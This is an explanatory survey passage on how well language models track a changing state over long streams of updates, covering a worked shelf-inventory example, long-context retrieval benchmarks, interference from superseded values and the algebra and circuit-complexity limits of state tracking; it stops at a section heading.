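# Testing whether language models track a changing state over long streams of updates

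## What it means to track a state through a stream of updates

State tracking means working out the current situation from a starting situation and an ordered series of changes. For example, a stock ledger gives an opening count and then lists deliveries, sales and transfers, from which a reader can compute the present stock. A chess game written as a list of moves has the same form, and so does a story in which people carry objects from room to room. The *state* is the set of values that hold at a given moment, an *update* is one event in the text that changes or could change the state, and an *update stream* is an initial state followed by a long ordered series of updates. Researchers test language models on such streams because the answer to a question about the present may not appear in any sentence of the text.

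### Tokens, windows and two kinds of model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, likens the window to a working memory and lists a capacity of one million tokens for current Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. If a short update such as "Add 15 to shelf A" takes ten tokens, a million-token window can hold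 100,000 of them, but Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps an internal representation of every token in its window and, at each new token, can use any of the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Attention only looks backwards, so later text cannot change the representations already formed of earlier text. *Trace as State* (Zou and Tang, 2026) starts from this limit. When the question comes at the end of a stream, the model processes every update before the question.

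A recurrent model also reads in order, but it carries forward a memory of fixed size, which it revises at each token. In the seven-billion-parameter design described in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a full attention layer stores about half a gigabyte for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a recurrent layer stores about one megabyte for a text of any length. The drawback of the smaller memory is that recurrent models struggle to copy or recall exact passages. Several recent models are hybrids that mix the two kinds of layer.

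*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) had two small hybrids read a text, then erased either the attention record or the recurrent memory before asking about it. With only the attention record, the models kept 64 to 98% of their usual accuracy at looking up items from a short list or dictionary. With only the recurrent memory, they scored zero, although that memory did preserve information such as which language to reply in. These were lookup tasks, so the result does not show what the recurrent layers contribute when a value has to change.

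Revising its memory at every token does not guarantee that a model can keep a running tally. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) argued on theoretical grounds that several popular recurrent designs of the time could not compose permutations, the mathematical form of following a long series of swaps. Its experiments confirmed that these designs struggled with the task.

### The formal definition and a worked example

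Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, a set of long-context tests, define the task with a semiautomaton. This is a finite set of states Q together with a set of transformations M, each of which turns one state into another. Given an initial state q₀ and updates m₁, …, m_T, state tracking is the ability to compute the final state q_T, where

q_t = m_t(q_{t−1}) for t = 1, …, T,

and therefore

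q_T = m_T(… m₂(m₁(q₀)) …).

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) writes the same recursion as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t). *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which uses chess, points out that if the rules are known, the initial state and the list of actions determine the final state, so a test of state tracking can have an exact answer key. Under this definition, any procedure that produces q_T counts as tracking the state. The definition also allows T to grow without the state growing. Each step stays easy, and a patient person with pen and paper could get every one right, but a single missed update can make the final state wrong.

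Take two shelves. Shelf A holds 40 items and shelf B holds 20, and then seven updates follow.

| Step | Update | Shelf A | Shelf B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial state | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | Add 15 to A | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | Remove 8 from A | 47 | 20 |
| 3 | Swap the contents of A and B | 20 | 47 |
| 4 | A recount sets A to 30 | 30 | 47 |
| 5 | Remove 12 from A | 18 | 47 |
| 6 | Swap the contents of A and B | 47 | 18 |
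| 7 | Add 5 to A | 52 | 18 |

The model receives the initial state and the updates but not the two right-hand columns. The answer is A = 52 and B = 18, and neither value appears in the text, where the only quantities are 40, 20, 15, 8, 30, 12 and 5.

In the notation above, a state is a pair (a, b) and q₀ is (40, 20). "Add 15 to A" is the function that takes (a, b) to (a + 15, b). The swap takes (a, b) to (b, a), and the recount takes (a, b) to (30, b), discarding the old value of a. Composed in order, the seven updates form one function that takes (a, b) to (a + 12, 18), so the 20 items that began on shelf B don't affect the outcome. The recount is of shelf A, but it determines the final count on shelf B because the second swap moves the recounted pile there. Someone who followed every addition, removal and recount but missed the swaps would report 23 items on shelf A.

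We can ask three questions about this stream. The first is *What was the result of the recount?* One sentence contains the answer, 30, and a search for the word "recount" finds it. The second is *What is the latest recorded count for shelf A?* The answer is again 30, but the text records two counts for that shelf, 40 at the start and 30 later, so a search has to return both and keep the later one. The 40 is a superseded value, meaning that it was once correct but has since been replaced. A hundred more recounts would add a hundred candidates to the search results, but the answer would still be a copy of one of them.

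*How many items does shelf A hold now?* The answer is 52, but no search of the text returns it. A search returns 30, the most recent count the text gives for shelf A.

An answer is derived if no passage in the text already states it, even if all its words appear there. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses streams about objects in boxes. In one example, a peach starts in Box 1, someone puts a watch into Box 1, and an apple moves there from Box 0. The text mentions all three objects, but no sentence lists them together as the contents of Box 1.

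### Three ways of answering

A model can answer by *span retrieval*, finding a passage that already contains the answer and copying it. This is enough for the question about the recount. It is also enough for the question about the latest recorded count if the model has a rule for choosing the latest passage.

In *query-time reconstruction*, the model waits for the question, then gathers the updates that can affect the answer and computes from them. For shelf A, it can do this by working backwards. The last update added 5 to A. Before that came a swap, so the rest of the pile was previously on B. The removal of 12 and the recount both happened on A while this pile was on B, so they didn't affect it. Before the earlier swap, the pile was on A, where it started at 40, gained 15 and lost 8. The total is 40 + 15 − 8 + 5 = 52. The model has to work out which updates are relevant, because two of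 the lines that name shelf A don't affect the answer, and both swaps do even though they add and remove nothing.

A *running state* is a representation of the current state that the model revises as it reads each update, before it sees a question. This is like going down the table one row at a time and keeping only the latest pair. When the question comes, the model reads the value from the running state.

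An answer of 52 rules out span retrieval, barring a lucky guess, because there was no span to copy. It does not distinguish reconstruction from a running state, since both yield 52 for shelf A and 18 for shelf B. Tang and colleagues treated these two as rival hypotheses, looked inside several models, and found evidence favouring reconstruction when the question is asked.

Reconstructing the state requires the updates to still be available when the question arrives. Keeping a running state does not, but that state must cover everything a later question might be about. *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (Pari, Bahlous-Boldi and Agrawal, 2026) describes this problem in recurrent models that read their input once, where the model must compress each item before its later use is known.

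Tracking a state can take far more memory when the initial state arrives after the updates. Suppose the opening counts for the two shelves came after the seven updates. With no pair to revise along the way, the reader would have to store what the updates do to every possible starting pair. In this example, a short rule is enough (add 12 to whatever A began with, and B holds 18). Zou and Tang describe the worst case, where no short rule exists. If one state takes b bits to write down, there are 2^b states, and a processor that learns the initial state first needs b bits of memory. If it learns the initial state last, it may have to distinguish every function from states to states, which takes b × 2^b bits. With b = 10, that is 10 bits against 10,240. This worst case is for a processor that reads its input once, and Zou and Tang do not offer it as a literal model of everyday long-context tasks.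 In most tests the initial state comes first and only the question comes last, which is much less demanding.

Researchers use the word "latent" in two senses, which can cause confusion. The number 52 is latent in the shelf stream because the text determines it without stating it. A representation is latent in a model when it is in the model's activations and not in any text the model has written. Mozer and colleagues use both senses. They define state tracking as updating latent variables that reflect a changing environment, and they also discuss "latent thought" models, which feed their own activations back in as input. A value can be latent in the first sense but not the second. For example, a model that writes "A 55, B 20" after the first update, and does the same after each later update, has computed values that the stream never states, but it has written them out.

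Mozer and colleagues asked the Fast version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply only "higher" or "lower" to their guesses. It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, and no number satisfies all three replies. Nothing in the conversation determined the secret number, so if there was one, it could only have been inside the model. The model could also have answered consistently without choosing a number, by tracking the range its earlier replies had left open, but it failed to do that too.

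### Counting, pattern learning and other neighbours

Many long-context tests require a model to use the whole text but not its order. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests aggregation. A model must classify each of many items and then report, for example, the most frequent label. No passage states that answer either, but shuffling the items doesn't change it, and a simple program could label them one at a time and add up the results. Order does matter in the shelf stream, where moving only the recount to the front changes the final counts to 42 and 8.

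Counting is better seen as a special case of state tracking than as its opposite. Without the recount and the swaps, the shelf stream reduces to 40 + 15 − 8 − 12 + 5 for shelf A, which comes to 40 in any order. This still fits the formal definition, since a running total is a state. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats adding up a list of integers as a standard example of the general problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares parity (whether a string of binary digits has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones) with the composition of permutations. In both, each new value depends only on the previous value and the next symbol, but the order of the symbols matters only for the permutations. Counting is still a weak test, because a model can pass it without tracking the order of the updates.

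Yen and colleagues distinguish state tracking from inferring a pattern from examples, although in both tasks the answer is missing from the text. In one of their pattern tests, a model reads a long record of rock-paper-scissors games and predicts how the players are likely to move next. A longer record gives more evidence of the players' habits and so allows a better estimate, but the best possible answer is still a set of probabilities. A longer stream of shelf updates adds steps but no better evidence, and the correct answer remains a single exact value.

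### Where agents need it

An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps, and its own actions are updates to the state it must track. A coding agent that has edited a file forty times must track the file's current contents. The listing it printed at the start is out of date, but it is still in the context window and looks exactly like a current one. Yen and colleagues give coding agents as a leading example, noting that besides finding the relevant code, such an agent must track the condition of the repository and its progress on each objective after many edits. The same problem arises for an agent that manages accounts through transfers, refunds and corrections, and for one that follows a long project in which people revise earlier decisions.

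Often the agent can open the file or query the account again, which takes an extra step but turns tracking back into retrieval. This works only if some outside system holds the current value, and for many things, such as what a client has agreed to over two months of messages, there may be no such system.

A model can also lose track of the state when a long history is summarised. Anthropic explains that when a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the application has Claude summarise it, and the summary, which may leave out details, replaces the original text. Suppose this happens after step 5 in the table, and the summary records the 18 items on shelf A but omits the 47 on shelf B. If the next update swaps the contents of the two shelves, Claude can't work out what shelf A now holds, because the earlier updates it would need are no longer in the context window.

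## Retrieval tests and what they leave unmeasured

Most tests of long context resemble the question about the recount. A researcher plants a fact in a long text, and the model has to find and copy it. Later versions made the fact harder to find, or required the model to follow a chain of facts or count them. Almost none of these tests include a later sentence that changes what an earlier one established, so a model can score well without tracking a state.

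### How a needle-in-a-haystack test works

In the passkey test, the planted fact is a random five-digit number. Mohtashami and Jaggi introduced the test in *Landmark Attention* (2023), which proposed a way for transformers to read longer texts. Their filler was a handful of sentences about green grass and a blue sky, repeated to the desired length. *LongHeads* (2024) used the test at eight lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, placing the number at 50 random positions for each length. Every model found the number in texts no longer than those in its training. In longer texts, the unmodified model failed completely, and two methods for extending its context fell below 20% accuracy past 16,000 tokens. The test is meant to detect models that accept a long text without an error but cannot use most of it.

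Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test, from later in 2023, replaced the number with a sentence and the repeated filler with real prose. It works as follows:

1. Join essays by the investor Paul Graham until the text (the haystack) reaches a chosen length, such as 64,000 tokens.
2. Insert an unrelated sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth, such as a quarter of the way down.
3. Ask a question that the needle answers.
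4. Grade the reply against the needle.
5. Repeat at other lengths and depths, and colour a grid by score.

In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a rerun posted on OpenAI's developer forum, the needle is a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model is asked what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco is.

The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* show the charts that made the test famous. The GPT-4 chart covers 15 depths at each of 15 lengths, up to 128,000 tokens. In long texts, GPT-4's recall began to fail when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way through. The Claude 2.1 chart covers 35 depths at each of 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and the model's accuracy fell as the text grew. The test probably spread because it needs no human annotation, works at any length, and shows weak regions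 of the context window as patches of red on the chart.

Failures on the needle test soon became rare. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, found nearly perfect scores on the original test among the 17 models they evaluated. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, complained that new models routinely produced all-green charts, indicating success in every cell, and that the default setup used the same needle in each cell and had GPT-3.5 grade the replies from 1 to 10. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that all three models in the series retrieved the needle at every position up to a million tokens.

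A model can pass a retrieval test about San Francisco by searching for the city's name and copying the sentence around it. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber made this shortcut less useful by varying how closely the question's wording matched the sentence containing the answer. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on questions such as what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. The models could answer in short texts even when the match was loose, but as the text grew, their accuracy fell faster for loose matches than for close ones. Adding one distractor, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate, also lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

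One of these distractors was advice that the writer had once thought the best, "but not anymore". This resembles a superseded value, but the retraction is in the same sentence, so a model can reject it without reading anything else. In an update stream, a line becomes outdated only because of another line.

### Longer searches

RULER, a test suite by Hsieh and colleagues, extends the needle test to 13 tasks. In its multi-key version, the text contains many needles of the same form, each giving a "magic number" for a different keyword, and the model must report the number for one keyword. The simplest strategy is to find the exact keyword and copy its number. Even so, the score of Yi-34B, one of the models tested, fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when the whole text consisted of such needles. The model often returned a number that appeared near the correct one in the text.

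A model can solve RULER's variable-tracking task by repeated search, though the task sounds much closer to state tracking. The text contains scattered lines such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model must list every variable with the value 12345. It can search for 12345, note the name beside it, search for that name, and continue until the chain ends. Each variable receives a value only once, so the order of the lines doesn't affect the answer.

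If the line X1 = 500 were added at the end of the text, X1 would drop out of the answer, but X2 and X3 would stay because they had already copied the old value. If it were added right after the first line, all three would drop out. RULER has no such lines, and *ATANT v1.1* (2026), which compares tests of memory and long context, notes that no RULER task involves an update.

RULER did distinguish among the models of its time. GPT-4 averaged 96.6% over the 13 tasks at 4,000 tokens and 81.2% at 128,000, while the larger Llama 3.1 model fell from 96.5% to 66.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro still averaged 94.4% at the longest length, which left little room for later models to improve.

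MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, makes the candidates harder to tell apart. The text is a long synthetic conversation in which a user repeatedly requests short pieces of writing. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical, for example for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the third. It has to distinguish these requests from similar ones, which may include a story about tapirs or a poem about frogs, and count them. The correct answer depends on the order of the poems, but the poems themselves never change.

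Mai and Attia describe how the open version of MRCR is scored in *HELM Long Context* (2025), Stanford CRFM's public leaderboard for long-context tests. The model must begin its reply with a given random string, and a program then measures how closely the rest matches the original text. Developers' previously published scores on MRCR and the needle test were not comparable because they came from different versions of each test.

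GPT-4.1 found every needle in inputs of up to a million tokens, but at that length it scored only 46.3% on the easiest form of MRCR, which has two identical requests. A perfect needle score therefore did not predict a high score even on a harder retrieval test. Scores have since risen quickly. The table gives results near a million tokens for MRCR v2 with eight identical requests. The first three come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog survey from March, and the last two from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

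| Model | Input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1M | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512K–1M | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1M | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512K–1M | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512K–1M | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Choosing among similar passages in a long text was a serious weakness in early 2026, but the best models now do it almost without error.

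GraphWalks, which OpenAI released alongside its version of MRCR, fills the context window with a network, written as a list of links from one node to another. The nodes have meaningless hexadecimal names. The model starts at one node and must return all the nodes a given number of links away. It can look up the links out of the starting node, then the links out of each node it finds, skipping nodes it has already visited. OpenAI designed the task so that reading the list once from start to finish would not be enough, because a link needed in the third round of lookups may appear near the start of the list.

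In GraphWalks, a model has to track its own progress through a network, which is a small changing state, but the network stays fixed and the lines describing it could come in any order. Hong and colleagues add that a longer GraphWalks text also contains a larger network, so a falling score may reflect a harder search as well as a longer text. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7% on texts under 128,000 tokens and 19% on longer ones. According to Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 later scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million.

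### Counting, carrying and editing a list

In all of these tests except GraphWalks, a model can ignore nearly all of the text once it has found the right lines. But many questions in OOLONG, where a model labels many items and counts the labels, depend on every line. Some questions also ask about dates, such as whether a label became more common after a certain month, but each line has its own date, so the model can still answer by filtering and counting.

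Most of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested on OOLONG scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. The models could label the lines well enough but had trouble finding and combining them. DeepSeek R1 did worse than random guessing on the synthetic questions. It tended to write out a label for every example, and 56% of its reasoning texts ended without an answer. OOLONG scores numerical answers as 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error, so a count that is off by two still gets 0.56.

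BABILong comes closer to testing state tracking. It takes short simulated stories about people walking between rooms and picking things up, and scatters their sentences through old books. In one example, Mary gets the milk and then travels to the hallway, and the model is asked where the milk is. The answer depends on the order of the sentences, and the second one moves the milk without mentioning it. But the text names the hallway, and a model can find it with two lookups, one for who last took the milk and one for where that person last went. The hardest of the three main question types can involve up to 320 facts, only three of which are needed to answer.

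Kuratov and colleagues also tried a search system that selected passages for the model to read. It answered about 60% of single-fact questions correctly, but did worse than random guessing when the answer needed two or three facts. A search for "milk" returns the first sentence about Mary but can easily miss the second. The models also had trouble combining facts when all filler was removed and no search was needed. Median accuracy was 99% for questions that needed one fact, 64% for two and 38% for three. These results are for 2024 models, but they show that a model can be good at finding a single fact and much worse at combining several, even in a text of a few lines.

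Latent List is a task in Michelangelo, a 2024 set of tests from Google DeepMind. A program modifies a list, and the model must give a result that depends on the final contents. For example, if the list [4, 9, 2] gains a 7 at the end, is reversed and then loses its 9, it becomes [7, 2, 4]. No line of the program contains that final list, so the model has to carry out the operations in order, which makes the task an early step towards testing state tracking over long texts.

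However, the number of operations that matter stays fixed as the text grows, and the rest is padding. Hong and colleagues report that padding with print statements, which don't change the list, hurt performance less than padding with operations that cancelled each other out, such as adding a 5 and immediately removing it. A model can skip a print statement without tracking the list, but to skip a cancelling pair it must first do a little state tracking to work out that the two lines undo each other.

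### When the same key changes hundreds of times

Finding the latest reading in a blood-pressure log falls between retrieval and tracking, like the question about the latest recorded count. It requires no calculation, but the log contains many older readings that look like the right answer. Psychologists call the resulting problem proactive interference, in which earlier learning disrupts the recall of newer information.

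*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests this with a stream of key-value pairs. Each key is a category, such as "visual art" or "landform", and its values are words from that category. In the main experiment, 46 keys each receive between 3 and 400 values. The updates come in random order, except that no key appears twice in a row, and at the end the model must report the latest value of every key. At the largest setting, the stream has 18,400 pairs, of which 46 hold the answers. A short program could solve the task by overwriting the stored value each time a key appeared, because each new value makes that key's earlier values irrelevant.

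Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates,

accuracy ≈ a − b · log(n),

where n is the number of updates per key, and a and b depend on the model. Each doubling of the history therefore cost about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized models began with perfect scores and, with one exception, were at zero by 400 updates per key. The largest ones declined more slowly and kept relatively high accuracy. Among open models, size predicted resistance to interference and the advertised window length did not, although the two together explained only 26% of the variation.

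With few updates, a model that answered incorrectly usually gave a value from just before the correct one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from much further back. With the most updates, the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared or one of the first few values for the key.

More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the stream fixed and varied only the number of keys the model had to report. All 46 keys received 125 or 350 updates. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect when it had to report two keys and below 5% when it had to report 46. Neither length nor the number of old values can explain this difference, because both stayed the same. The control shows that the model does worse when it has to keep many keys apart at once. A cleaner test of interference would hold the length and the number of questions fixed and replace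 old values with unrelated filler. The best evidence that old values interfere is how often the models gave them as answers.

Instructing the models to disregard all earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered among the updates just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the model appeared to answer, so that the earlier updates looked like a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But this method discards everything before the fake exchange, so it would be harmful in a stream where old events still matter.

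Writing reasoning text did not help in three of the four pairs of models compared. DeepSeek R1 did worse than DeepSeek V3, its counterpart without reasoning, once each key had more than 12 updates. Reasoning models also ran out of room on tests longer than about 100 updates.

Wang and Sun conclude that language models have a limited working memory, separate from the context window. This fits the data for the models they tested, but their experiments ended in May 2025, and their claim that the limit is inherent to transformers needs stronger support. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR score suggests that current models are much better at distinguishing the requested item from similar ones. However, MRCR does not directly test overwriting, because a new tapir poem does not cancel the old ones.

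### Why good recall does not predict good tracking

Most long tasks still require recall. A model that cannot find an update in its context window cannot apply it when answering a question, so a failed needle test at 200,000 tokens is a good reason to expect trouble with a stream of that length. Needle tests are also an easy way to check whether a developer's stated window is usable at all.

Passing a retrieval test is much less informative than failing one. A retrieval question usually contains the words or the key that lead to the answer, whereas a question about a changing state may share no words with the updates that determine its answer. In the shelf stream, suppose someone adds 6 items to shelf B just after the recount. That update doesn't mention shelf A, but the later swap moves shelf B's items there, so the final count for A becomes 58 instead of 52. A model could quote the update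 perfectly on request and still fail to include the 6 items when asked about shelf A.

A model that has found every relevant update must still apply them in the right order. Retrieval tests do not measure this step because their answers are in the text, and *LEAPS* separates recall from state tracking for the same reason. Stronger models may well improve at both, but a score for one does not measure the other.

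*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) shows the gap between retrieval and state tracking by asking both kinds of question about the same stream. It tests Jev, a model that chooses between given options in a single pass. Jev was correct in all 105 retrieval conditions, with texts of up to 20,000 tokens, up to 64 options and the target at any depth. In logs of changes to several users' projects, Jev could identify each change when asked about it. When asked which projects a user currently had, it became less accurate as soon as the answer depended on two updates, and with 16 updates its accuracy was between 53% and 80%.

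Of the 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the same user and only 3 confused one user with another. Jev had usually found the right person but left out the later changes. These errors resemble those in Wang and Sun's experiment, but Jev had at most 16 updates to track and could find all of them. The probability Jev gave to the correct option began to fall before its accuracy did. That probability averaged 0.93 in the multi-update conditions where Jev still made no mistakes, and about 0.5 at 16 updates.

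## Kinds of update and how hard each is to compose

How hard a thousand updates are to follow depends on what each one does. If every update sets a shelf to a new count, a reader needs only the last one for each shelf. But if every update swaps the contents of two shelves, the reader has to apply all thousand in order. Wang and Sun tested only updates that overwrite a value. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) observes that a language model usually reads a single event correctly, and that the difficulty is in composition, meaning working out the combined effect of many events.

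Kinds of update can be ranked algebraically by how hard they are to compose. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, a November 2026 paper from the research institute Ai2, introduces StateBench, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty built on this ranking.

### Monoids and the word problem

A monoid is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into one element of the same set. The rule, written ·, must be associative, meaning that (x · y) · z = x · (y · z). The set must also contain an identity, an element that leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. The whole numbers form a monoid under addition, with 0 as the identity.

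In state tracking, the elements of the monoid are updates, and combining two means doing one after the other. The identity is the update that does nothing. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* gives the example of a world with a single light switch, whose monoid has two elements, "leave" and "flip". Two flips combine into "leave". *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) explains that any system with finitely many states has such a monoid, which consists of the functions that the updates perform on the states and every function that results from composing them.

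The word problem for a monoid is to take a list of elements (a word) and find the single element they combine into. For the light switch, the word "flip, leave, flip, flip" combines into "flip". The seven updates to shelves A and B also form a word, which combines into the function from (a, b) to (a + 12, 18). The monoid for the shelves is infinite because a shelf can hold any number of items. The theory behind StateBench covers finite monoids, so StateBench's numbers wrap around at some maximum, like the hours on a clock.

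Associativity lets us group the updates however we like, as long as we keep their order. Two people could each compose half of a stream and then combine their results. With enough people working in parallel, eight updates take three rounds of pairwise combining and 64,000 updates take sixteen. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the stream's length, and even this slow growth is a problem for transformers.

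### The four levels

At the easiest level, each variable receives a value once and keeps it:

A = 4, B = 7, C = 9.

The value of A is 4, whatever comes later. This level is called r-trivial. A monoid M is r-trivial if xM = yM only when x = y, where xM is the set of everything x can become when more updates follow it. So if later updates can turn x into y and y back into x, then x and y are the same. Li and Cotterell, in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), match r-trivial monoids with partially ordered automata, which never return to a state they have left.

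At the next level, new values can replace old ones:

A = 4, B = 7, A = 2, A = 9, B = 1.

The final state is A = 9 and B = 1. This stream is *aperiodic*, which means that repeating any update eventually stops making a difference. Formally, for every x there is an n such that xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹. For example, setting A to 9 twice does the same as setting it once. The stream isn't r-trivial, because A could go from 2 to 9 and back to 2.

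The third level changes a value relative to itself, so that x becomes x + d mod N. The remainder after division by N replaces any total that reaches N. With N = 10, we keep only the last digit:

A = 4, add 3 (A is 7), add 5 (A is 2), set A to 6, add 7 (A is 3).

Repeating an addition never settles on one value. If we start from 4, add 3 each time and keep only the last digit, we get 7, 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1 and then 4 again. This level is called *soluble*. A group is a monoid in which every element can be undone by some element, and a monoid is soluble if we can break down every group inside it into counters that wrap around.

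At the hardest level, which StateBench calls *general finite*, variables can exchange their values:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Swap A and B | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Swap B and C | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Set A to 2 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Swap A and C | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Each level includes the ones before it. At the first two levels, a model can answer by retrieving a span of the text. In the third stream, the final value is 3, but 3 appears in the text only as an amount to add. In the fourth, the final value of B appears in the text, but as the starting value of C.

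### Why swaps are hard

The order of two swaps can change the outcome, in which case the swaps are said not to commute. If the letters start as ABC, swapping places 1 and 2 gives BAC, and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives BCA. In the reverse order, swapping places 2 and 3 gives ACB, and then swapping places 1 and 2 gives CAB.

A stream of updates can be easy to track even when their order matters. "Set A to 4" and "set A to 2" don't commute, but the later one always overwrites the earlier one, so a reader can discard the earlier one. Every addition counts, but a reader can add them up in any order. Swaps are harder because a reader can neither discard the earlier ones nor reorder them.

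Three items are still manageable, because two counters can describe every arrangement of them. If the items are the letters A, B and C in a repeating cycle, so that A follows C, each arrangement runs either forwards (ABC, BCA, CAB) or backwards (ACB, CBA, BAC). Its direction and first letter therefore identify it. Every swap of neighbouring letters reverses the direction. Swapping places 2 and 3 leaves the first letter unchanged. Swapping places 1 and 2 changes the first letter to the next one in the cycle if the arrangement ran forwards, and to the previous one if it ran backwards.

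Swapping places 1 and 2 in ABC therefore gives BAC, which starts with B and runs backwards. Then swapping places 2 and 3 keeps the B and restores the direction, giving BCA as before. The direction depends on the number of swaps modulo 2, and the first letter on a sum of steps modulo 3. Composing swaps becomes two addition problems, and the running count of swaps determines whether each step is added or subtracted.

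Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that we can decompose any finite monoid in a similar way. Their theorem gives a chain of simple machines that together simulate the monoid, with each machine's input depending on the states of the machines before it. This is loosely like factoring a whole number into primes, although a monoid can have more than one such decomposition.

The building blocks correspond to the levels of StateBench. An r-trivial monoid needs only latches, which stay set once they are set. An aperiodic monoid needs flip-flops, which remember the last value written to them. A soluble monoid may also need counters modulo a prime number. Any other monoid needs at least one non-commutative simple group, a set of reversible updates that no chain of counters can reproduce.

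Rearrangements of four items can still be reduced to a longer chain of counters, but rearrangements of five cannot. The 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps form A5, the smallest non-commutative simple group. All 120 form S5, which researchers use as the standard hard case. Merrill and colleagues describe it as a shell game with five objects. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, even answering a question about one object, "where does ball 5 end up?", for every possible series of swaps requires solving the word problem for S5. The same structure can appear in chess moves, computer programs and stories about people who exchange things.

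### What a transformer can do in one pass

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input. These circuits have threshold gates, which turn on when at least a given number of their inputs are on, so the circuits are good at counting. *M²RNN* (2026) places simple tracking problems such as parity in this class.

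NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains the word problem of every finite monoid, because a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. It also contains TC0.

In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the word problem of every finite non-soluble group, including S5, is complete for NC1. "Complete" means that a very simple procedure can turn any instance of a problem in NC1 into a list of permutations to compose. If constant-depth threshold circuits could solve the S5 problem at every length, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1, and their class, TC0, would equal NC1. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) also builds on Barrington's result.

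A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the text, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers fall within TC0 if the precision of their numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can track five swapped objects over streams of every length when it answers in one pass. This limit does not apply to a model that writes out a step for each update.

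The argument does not rule out success at any particular length, since a large enough transformer might handle every stream of 40 swaps, or of 4,000, and still fail at some greater length. It also covers only the worst case, so a transformer might still get most random streams right. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives a version for average streams, but it has to assume that constant-depth threshold circuits fail on at least one stream at every sufficiently large length.

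Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but the question still appears to be open, even though AI systems settled several old problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's results up to October 7, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of its titles concerns this separation. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), posted on Computational Complexity on November 24, discusses Anthropic's proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and concludes that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, also from November, still calls TC0 ≠ NC1 a conjecture. *M²RNN* places the S5 problem strictly beyond transformers without stating that this depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, which is a stronger claim than the known results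 support.

### Attention and numerical precision

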